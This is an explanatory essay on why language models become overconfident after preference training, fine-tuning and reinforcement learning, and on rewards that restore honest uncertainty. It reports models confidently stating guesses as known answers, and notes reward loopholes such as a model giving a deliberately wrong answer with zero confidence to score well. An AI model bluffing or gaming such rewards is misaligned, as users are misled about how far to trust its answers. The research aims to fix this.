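Most of the fall in wrong answers came from knowing more. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of only 4%, so a model can learn to decline most of the questions it can't answer. A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Earlier in the year, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

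When Fable 5.2 committed to an answer, it was right about 87% of the time. This doesn't measure calibration directly, because whether the model is overconfident depends on how sure its answers sounded, which the test doesn't score.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

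Models can present guesses as if they were known answers, even when nobody could know the answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the detail that made a question answerable, such as what or whom it referred to, and gave the altered questions to five recent open models. The models asked for clarification only 34% of the time and answered the rest, with nothing in their wording to show that they were guessing.

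## What else could explain the loss of calibration?

Training can make an assistant overconfident even if raters don't care how sure an answer sounds. Preference training concentrates probability on the answers raters like. Supervised fine-tuning and training on checkable answers can also concentrate probability, without any raters, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Raters' preference for confident wording should mainly affect hedges. But some of the best-documented losses of calibration are in the probabilities of single answer letters, which have no tone.

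### Sharpening when raters ignore tone

Preference training can raise token confidence even if raters ignore tone, as the Nouakchott example showed. Suppose again that an assistant gives one plain answer 60% of the probability and another 40%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, its share rises to 92% at the optimum, although a reward gap of 1 means only 73% of raters prefer it.

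Whether this hurts calibration depends on what the raters know. Suppose the assistant starts out well calibrated, with its first answer right on 60% of such questions. If raters can't tell which answer is right and prefer the more familiar one, the assistant becomes 92% confident but is still right 60% of the time. If raters always recognise the right answer, that answer's share rises from 60% to 92%, or from 40% to 83%. The assistant's favourite answer is then always right, so the assistant is underconfident. But the raters' knowledge of these questions may not help the assistant with new ones, while its tendency to concentrate on one answer could still carry over.

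In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the effect to the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its reference model. With β = 1, the assistant's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. In the example, this gives the first answer 80%, more than either the reference model's 60% or the raters' 73%. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this. If the reference model gives a common answer 99% and a rare one 1%, the assistant still gives the common answer 97%, even when 73% of raters prefer the rare one. The researchers call the extreme form, in which minority preferences nearly disappear, preference collapse.

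They also trained two small models with a different penalty, designed to make the assistant choose answers in the same proportions as the raters. The mismatch between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. So the original penalty contributes to the mismatch, at least when the choice is between whole answers. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were true.

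Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the assistant puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They tested four open models, and the three trained with DPO had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.20 on a mix of three tests. These figures aren't typical, because the researchers chose models with poor calibration. They left out the official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was fairly well calibrated.

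Sharpening makes probabilities uniformly too extreme, an error that a single temperature setting should correct. In the three DPO models, adjusting the temperature reduced average ECE from 0.18 to 0.09 on questions like those used to choose the setting, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 on a separate science test. Sharpening therefore seems to account for about half of the error in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

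Sharpening at the optimum doesn't predict whether a model will hedge more or less. If raters reward "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" equally, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

### Fine-tuning without preference data

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use comparisons between answers, so raters' choices can't directly cause any loss of calibration at this stage. Its loss function is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so with enough varied examples a model does best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it is right. But fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining data and usually contain one answer per question, so a model that memorises them can keep lowering its loss by giving those answers probabilities closer to 100%. The examples can also teach a model to answer without hedging, even when it is unsure. This can happen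 if a model gives the answer "Nouakchott" a probability of 40% and then learns to imitate "It's Nouakchott".

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on three public collections of example answers. They then measured token confidence on two multiple-choice tests, one in 42 languages (Global MMLU) and a harder one in 29 (MMLU-ProX). The table shows ECE for two of the collections:

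| Model | Test | Base | After OpenHermes examples | After Tulu 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Global MMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | Global MMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Global MMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

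Calibration got worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. It worsened far more in the small Gemma model than in the other two models, and it improved in Mistral on the harder test. In Yoruba, which the examples did not include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with a softer target, which moved a tenth of the weight from the example's own token to all tokens equally. ECE fell in all twelve comparisons, and Gemma's worst case fell from 0.317 to 0.044. Accuracy never dropped by more than 0.2 percentage points. This supports the idea that training toward a single certain answer causes much of the overconfidence. Raters could still influence calibration indirectly, because many collections of examples include answers written by other assistants, which may have had preference training themselves.

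A different kind of test compares models from different stages of training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick answers at random in given proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They asked 200 times and measured the distance from the target as the share of answers that would have to change to match it. A model that always picks A has a distance of 0.3 from the 70/30 target. Averaged over five targets, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each had a distance of about 0.2. The tuned versions had distances of 0.34 for Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen. According to public descriptions, the tuned Mistral model had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, yet it deteriorated more than Llama, which had RLHF.

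The developers of OLMo-2 released a version after every stage, which allows a closer look:

| OLMo-2 version | Distance from target | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 | +0.031 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total increase. More training doesn't in itself harm calibration. A version of Qwen2.5 given trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly for coding, did slightly better than the base model (0.17 against 0.20).

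These distances show how far each stage narrows a model's choices, but they can't stand in for ECE, because picking at random is a different task from judging how likely an answer is to be right. The narrowing can leave a model's knowledge intact. When GPT-4o played individual respondents to 100 survey questions, its answers had a distance of 0.46 from those of real Americans, but the distance was only 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked it to estimate the percentages directly. A model's stated probabilities can therefore be more informative than the answers it generates, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated in several assistants.

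### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70, so a leaderboard would rank it higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale on which admitting ignorance might still score lower than a passable answer containing made-up facts. Backus and Little's experts had the same incentive, and they also preferred guessing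 when somebody checked only whether they were right.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) They want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few separate tests of made-up answers won't matter much if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

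*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism to reward models that penalise abstention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score next to each accuracy score, which they consider compatible with changing the scoring itself. The AA-Omniscience test's penalty for wrong answers corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

The weak point is the claim that benchmark scoring affects how models behave. A benchmark score doesn't change a model unless developers use it to choose their training methods or use the same scoring rule as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether different scoring would produce a different assistant. The pressure to guess also isn't overwhelming, since two Gemini models declined most of the AA-Omniscience questions they couldn't answer.

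If grading is the cause, the change should also be narrower than if raters prefer confidence. On a multiple-choice test, "I think it's B" earns the same mark as "It's B", so grading discourages "I don't know" but not "I think", and it doesn't affect stated percentages that nobody scores. If raters dislike doubt, both phrases should become rarer and the percentages less well calibrated.

Some confident-sounding errors can be explained without later training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make up answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Such a model could spread its probability over many dates and still produce a single date that reads like a plain claim. Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's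 birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The disagreement suggests that its token confidence in each date was low, but a user who asked once would have seen no sign of this in the wording.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no rater involved. This reward favours certainty too. Suppose a model faces many similar questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and it can't tell them apart. If it answers A 70% of the time, it is right on

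0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the questions. If it always answers A, it is right on 70%. Training therefore pushes its token confidence in A toward 100%, although its information supports only 70%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about whole solutions in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They claim that the best policy always puts all its probability on one correct solution. That is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions scores just as well. But all those solutions end in a correct answer, so the model still becomes certain of the answer. This certainty is justified on the training problems, but not when it carries over to problems the model gets wrong.

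Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training. The test also has only 30 problems, although the model attempted each one eight times. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training with right-or-wrong rewards substantially worsened calibration on tasks unlike those in training.

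#### When the algorithm itself exaggerates

Overconfidence can appear even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, which leaves incentives unchanged, but it then divides the difference by how much rewards vary within the group. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the model tries reports of 0.8 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, 0.9 does better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.69 if it doesn't, so honesty wins on average. With only two reports in the group, the division turns both differences into the same size, +1 for the better report and −1 for the worse. The report of 0.9 then earns

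0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

on average, and training reinforces the exaggeration.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B. The model stated the probability that disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, and its reward was the logarithmic score against real experiments. ECE was 0.29 after training with GRPO, but 0.04 or less with PPO, with another algorithm that compares answers in groups, and with GRPO without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same across all four. The reward and the data were identical, so neither can explain the difference. But the result applies to models trained to state probabilities, which ordinary training on mathematics doesn't require.

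#### Too much doubt as well as too much confidence

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that supervised fine-tuning leads to good calibration, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO sharpen confidence. They further trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with each method on the same seven tasks. They measured the model's token confidence in its answer's label. For open questions, they had the model judge its own answer and measured its token confidence in "Yes".

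| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 88% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 81% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 79% |

ECE fell under GRPO and DPO, contrary to what the theory suggests. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. That could account for most of the fall under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, and about two-thirds of the fall under DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much the first round damaged calibration.

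The detailed results are more revealing. Xie and colleagues sorted the model's answers to trivia questions by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the middle groups, with the model's average confidence next to the share of right answers:

| Group | No further training: confidence / right | GRPO: confidence / right | Supervised fine-tuning: confidence / right |
|---|---|---|---|
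| 4th | 98% / 34% | 0% / 30% | 31% / 23% |
| 5th | 100% / 45% | 1% / 44% | 46% / 44% |
| 6th | 100% / 59% | 96% / 67% | 64% / 64% |
| 7th | 100% / 74% | 100% / 79% | 78% / 81% |

After GRPO, the model was almost certain that answers in the fifth group were wrong, although 44% of them were right. It was almost certain that answers in the sixth group were right, although a third of them were wrong. A right-or-wrong reward encourages this, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the likelier verdict. A general preference for confident answers would have raised its confidence in the answers in both groups.

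Supervised fine-tuning made calibration much better in Xie and colleagues' experiments but mostly worse in Huang and colleagues'. The training data probably explain the difference. Xie and colleagues trained on examples from the same seven tasks as the test, including right and wrong answers for the model to judge. Huang and colleagues trained on general examples and tested the models on something else. A proper score such as the logarithmic loss rewards calibration on the data it is applied to, which doesn't guarantee calibration on other data.

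Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards don't score a stated percentage, so they neither directly inflate nor correct it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how reasoning models tend to state a narrow range of confidence levels, which makes it harder to improve them through later training. But training on checkable answers doesn't always lead to inflated confidence. On the life-expectancy questions described earlier, the reasoning models' stated probabilities were much better calibrated than those of the chat models.

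Such rewards can also reduce hedging even if nobody dislikes it. Suppose a model expresses doubt in half its answers to a question and certainty in the other half. Suppose also that 32% of the doubtful answers and 53% of the certain ones are right, as Zhou and colleagues found, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the share of certain answers rises to 59%, only because more of them are right. Accuracy also rises, to 89% for certain answers and 78% for doubtful ones, so losing hedges in this way needn't make the assistant overconfident.

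### Which causes fit which losses

Most assistants go through several of these stages, so the causes can add up. The table includes two effects from earlier sections: reward models are biased toward high confidence numbers, and models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

| Cause | Token confidence | Confidence stated as a number | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste for confident answers | Little direct effect on bare answers | Can rise if the reward model also favours high numbers | Fewer hedges |
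| Sharpening in preference training | Becomes too extreme | Could settle on one number, but direct evidence is lacking | No change if raters ignore tone |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Often rises too far, but can improve if the examples match the task | Could copy the examples, but direct evidence is lacking | Could become plainer by imitation |
| Tests with no credit for "I don't know" | No effect unless training uses the same rule | No direct effect | Fewer admissions of ignorance, but no reason for fewer hedges |
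| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Moves toward 0 or 1 | Becomes too extreme if GRPO trains the number itself; otherwise no direct pressure | Fewer hedges if hedged answers are wrong more often |
| Answers presented as the model's own | Rises when the model judges the answer | Rises | Unknown |

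## What makes honest uncertainty pay?

Training rewards honest uncertainty when it uses a proper scoring rule to compare an assistant's stated confidence with whether its answer was right. In two experiments, such rewards brought calibration error close to zero on the trained questions, though it stayed much higher on most new ones. Rewards for "I don't know" are harder to get right, because the model keeps guessing if they are too small and refuses questions it can answer if they are too large.

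### Paying for calibration

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained models to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer. With the confidence rescaled to a number q between 0 and 1, the reward is

log q if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

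If a model believes its answer is correct with probability p and reports confidence q, its expected score under the logarithmic rule is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this score with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so the model does best on average by reporting its true belief. A model with a belief of 0.6 averages −0.67 if it reports 0.6 and −0.98 if it reports 0.9. A wrong answer given with complete certainty would receive an infinite penalty, so the researchers restricted q to a range that stops just short of 0 and 1.

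A model scored only on calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues closed this loophole by having the model write its answer first and then training only the confidence number.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* closes it by paying for right answers as well. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score:

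1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

The expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model again does best to report q = p. Its expected score is then p², so it also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero.

The logarithmic score wouldn't work in this formula. An honest model's expected score would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A model whose best answer was 60% likely to be right would do better by deliberately giving a wrong one. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

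The table compares Rewarding Doubt with its starting model, Llama 3 8B. It compares RLCR with a model trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward, and both of these started from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. The last two columns give the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Method and test | ECE without the score | ECE with it | Right above wrong, without | Right above wrong, with |
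|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia (trained) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 59% | 86% |
| Rewarding Doubt, medical exams (new) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 51% | 66% |
| Rewarding Doubt, everyday knowledge (new) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 54% | 64% |
| RLCR, multi-step questions (trained) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 50% | 69% |
| RLCR, six other tests (new) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 50% | 68% |

Both methods hardly changed accuracy on the trained questions. They also made confidence a better guide to which answers were right, unlike Leng and colleagues' corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, which mostly lowered confidence across all answers. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.33 and PPO-C had an ECE of 0.36.

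The everyday-knowledge result shows how calibration can fail on new material. The trained model got 72% of those questions right, so reporting 100% confidence every time would have given an ECE of only 0.28. Its actual ECE was 0.29, which means it was underconfident on at least some of them. It had learned to report lower confidence on trivia and may have carried this over too strongly to everyday questions.

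The comparison makes RLCR look slightly better than it is, because the other model had never been trained to state its confidence. But practice in analysing uncertainty explains little of the gap. Prompting the other model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, did almost as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on new ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on answers marked right or wrong. The algorithm also matters. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO can reward exaggerated confidence even when it uses a proper score.

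### Calibrated to whose verdict?

Both methods need a way to mark answers right or wrong. For trivia, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the official one. RLCR required an exact match on its multi-step questions. The model therefore learns to predict how its answer will be marked. For a question like the capital of Mauritania, that is close to predicting whether the answer is true, but a business plan or a letter to a landlord may have no official answer to compare against.

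Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could supply the verdict instead. The reward model's verdict could bring back the original problem of overconfidence. If raters approve of 80% of a certain kind of answer but only 60% are right, the assistant does best under a proper score by reporting 80% confidence, which matches the approval rate but is 20 points higher than the share of answers that are correct.

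### Credit for "I don't know"

An assistant can also be honest by declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable credit c for "I don't know". Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays only if

p > (1 + c)/2

With no credit, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a credit of 0.5, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

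Models don't necessarily learn to apply such a threshold to each question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where abstaining would have earned a higher reward. At 1.25 times that penalty, it declined 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and 1% of the rest, which is roughly what a developer would want. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved. Answering would then have required 90% accuracy to earn more than abstaining, and the model reached only 77–80% on the problems it still attempted.

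#### Training on questions with no answer

These rewards don't depend on whether the question could have been answered. In Backus and Little's model, competent experts became willing to admit ignorance when this was checked. The equivalent in training is to use questions that the developer knows to be answerable or unanswerable.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, built such a test. One of their unanswerable questions asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. About 30% of the questions in their reinforcement learning were unanswerable, and the rewards depended on the type of question:

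| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

Replies in the right format always earned an extra point. A second AI model checked whether the explanation of what was missing matched a reference.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model abstained more often on unanswerable questions than its starting version and gave better explanations. Its results on these questions were competitive with those of much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, and it maintained its performance on answerable ones. These results can't be attributed entirely to the reward, because the model first had supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples that included well-explained abstentions.

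This reward leaves one kind of ignorance unpaid. If the model can tell that a question is answerable but doesn't know the answer, admitting it costs a point and a wrong guess costs nothing. More generally, let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable. A model with no chance of finding an answer and no idea what might be missing gets 0 for guessing and

0.3u − (1 − u)

for abstaining. It should therefore guess unless it is at least 77% sure that the question is unanswerable. If it can always identify what would be missing, the threshold falls to 50%. The incentives resemble those of Backus and Little's incompetent experts, many of whom kept bluffing under difficulty validation. An assistant that doesn't know the capital of Mauritania would still learn to guess.

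Penalizing wrong answers more than admissions of uncertainty would change this. Suppose the penalties on answerable questions were swapped, so that a wrong answer lost a point and "I don't know" lost nothing. A model that knew a question was answerable would then do best to answer only if it was more than 50% sure. However, Liang and colleagues added the penalty for abstaining to stop the model from refusing questions it could solve.

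Models also recognise some unanswerable questions more easily than others. *TIAR* (2026) describes another method for training models to abstain. In its results, models declined 96–100% of questions with unknown answers but only 46–47% of those built on a false premise. A developer who tested only one kind could badly misjudge how often an assistant declines unanswerable questions.

### Repairing confidence afterwards

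A developer can also leave the original rewards alone and correct the model's confidence later. Xie and colleagues did this by applying supervised fine-tuning to a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which cut its average ECE to 0.034.

The model's accuracy depended on the source of its training examples. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original worked solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but when they used the model's own correct solutions, it rose to 94.6%. With its own solutions, the model could learn to express its confidence more accurately without having to copy an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

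They also tested whether the repaired confidence was useful. The model answered trivia questions and looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

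This fix applies to token confidence, which users don't see. An application could use that confidence to decide when to search, but the training didn't require the answers themselves to sound less sure.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The application presents the assistant's answer as if the user had proposed it, then asks the assistant how likely it is to be right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, average expected calibration error (ECE) across six models was lower by 0.10 when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", by 0.18 when it was given as a percentage, and by 0.26 when it was given as a verbal phrase. For GPT-5.2, the respective reductions were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11.

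The benefit varies widely. For stated percentages, it was 0.35 in Qwen3 30B but 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The trick removes a bias toward the model's own answers but not other causes of overconfidence.

### When hedging becomes the safe choice

An assistant that loses points for confident errors may learn to hedge every answer. RLCR discourages this for stated confidence, because giving every answer the same middling confidence worsens the Brier score.

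Wording usually has no such score, so some developers penalise hedges directly. *ClaimDiff-RL*, the image-captioning method mentioned earlier, allows one hedge per 90 words and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × number of hedges over the limit)

Each excess hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five multiply it by 0.61. A program finds the hedges by matching words and phrases against a list. The list includes "about" and "approximately", so a caption could lose reward for describing a crowd as "about 200 people".

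The penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 hedges per 100 words. Captions contained 1.60 false claims on average without the penalty and 1.52 with it, so in this case errors didn't rise as hedging fell. The test used only 160 images and didn't measure whether the remaining hedges were on the uncertain claims.

A penalty for excess hedging rewards overconfidence again when it is larger than the expected benefit of hedging. For a caption that would otherwise score 0.8, one excess hedge lowers the score by about 0.076. If hedging a false claim avoids a loss of 0.1, the hedge raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 76% likely to be false. Below that threshold, the model does better to state the claim plainly, even if it is probably wrong. If hedging avoids a loss of less than 0.076, it never raises the expected score, however doubtful the claim.

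The limit also depends on the caption's length, not on the image, so a 180-word description gets two free hedges whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. The method's judge, an AI model that checks individual claims against the image, has a better rule. It is instructed to count a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, and to accept it if the image is ambiguous. This is a form of difficulty validation, and it discourages evasion without discouraging justified doubt. However, the length-based limit then adds a penalty for any hedges beyond the free ones, whether they are evasive or justified.

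A model can also play safe by leaving out facts, which a limit on hedges wouldn't detect. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that replacing its scoring method with a single overall score for each caption made the captions shorter, with fewer false claims but more facts left out.

### From an honest number to honest wording

An assistant could satisfy a scoring rule by writing "It's Nouakchott" and adding "Confidence: 6". If the application hides the number, the user sees the answer with no sign of doubt. Neither Rewarding Doubt nor RLCR scored the words around the number.

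Hedges are hard to convert into numbers because models use them inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence, then averaged these estimates for each hedge. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it with a typical error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different task.

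Many models at least kept their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A reader can learn more from whether such a model hedges at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

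Training can also target the wording. LACIE, an earlier method, uses a second AI model as the listener and rewards the assistant according to how that listener interprets its confidence. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison, LACIE's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.12, compared with 0.02 for Rewarding Doubt. The result depends on the listener, and people may interpret the same hedge differently, as bilingual participants in Rathi and colleagues' experiment did in Japanese and English.

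In the earlier model of a confidence bonus, putting more weight on accuracy reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. So a developer who rewards calibration and then trains the assistant on raters' choices could undo some of the gain, even with good wording.

Users may also reward overconfidence. Buyers in Radzevick and Moore's advice markets tended to choose the more confident adviser, so an assistant that honestly reports 60% confidence could lose customers to one that claims 95%. Giving a probability instead of saying "I'm not sure" may reduce that loss, as it did for Gaertig and Simmons's advisers, at least on questions that nobody could answer for certain.
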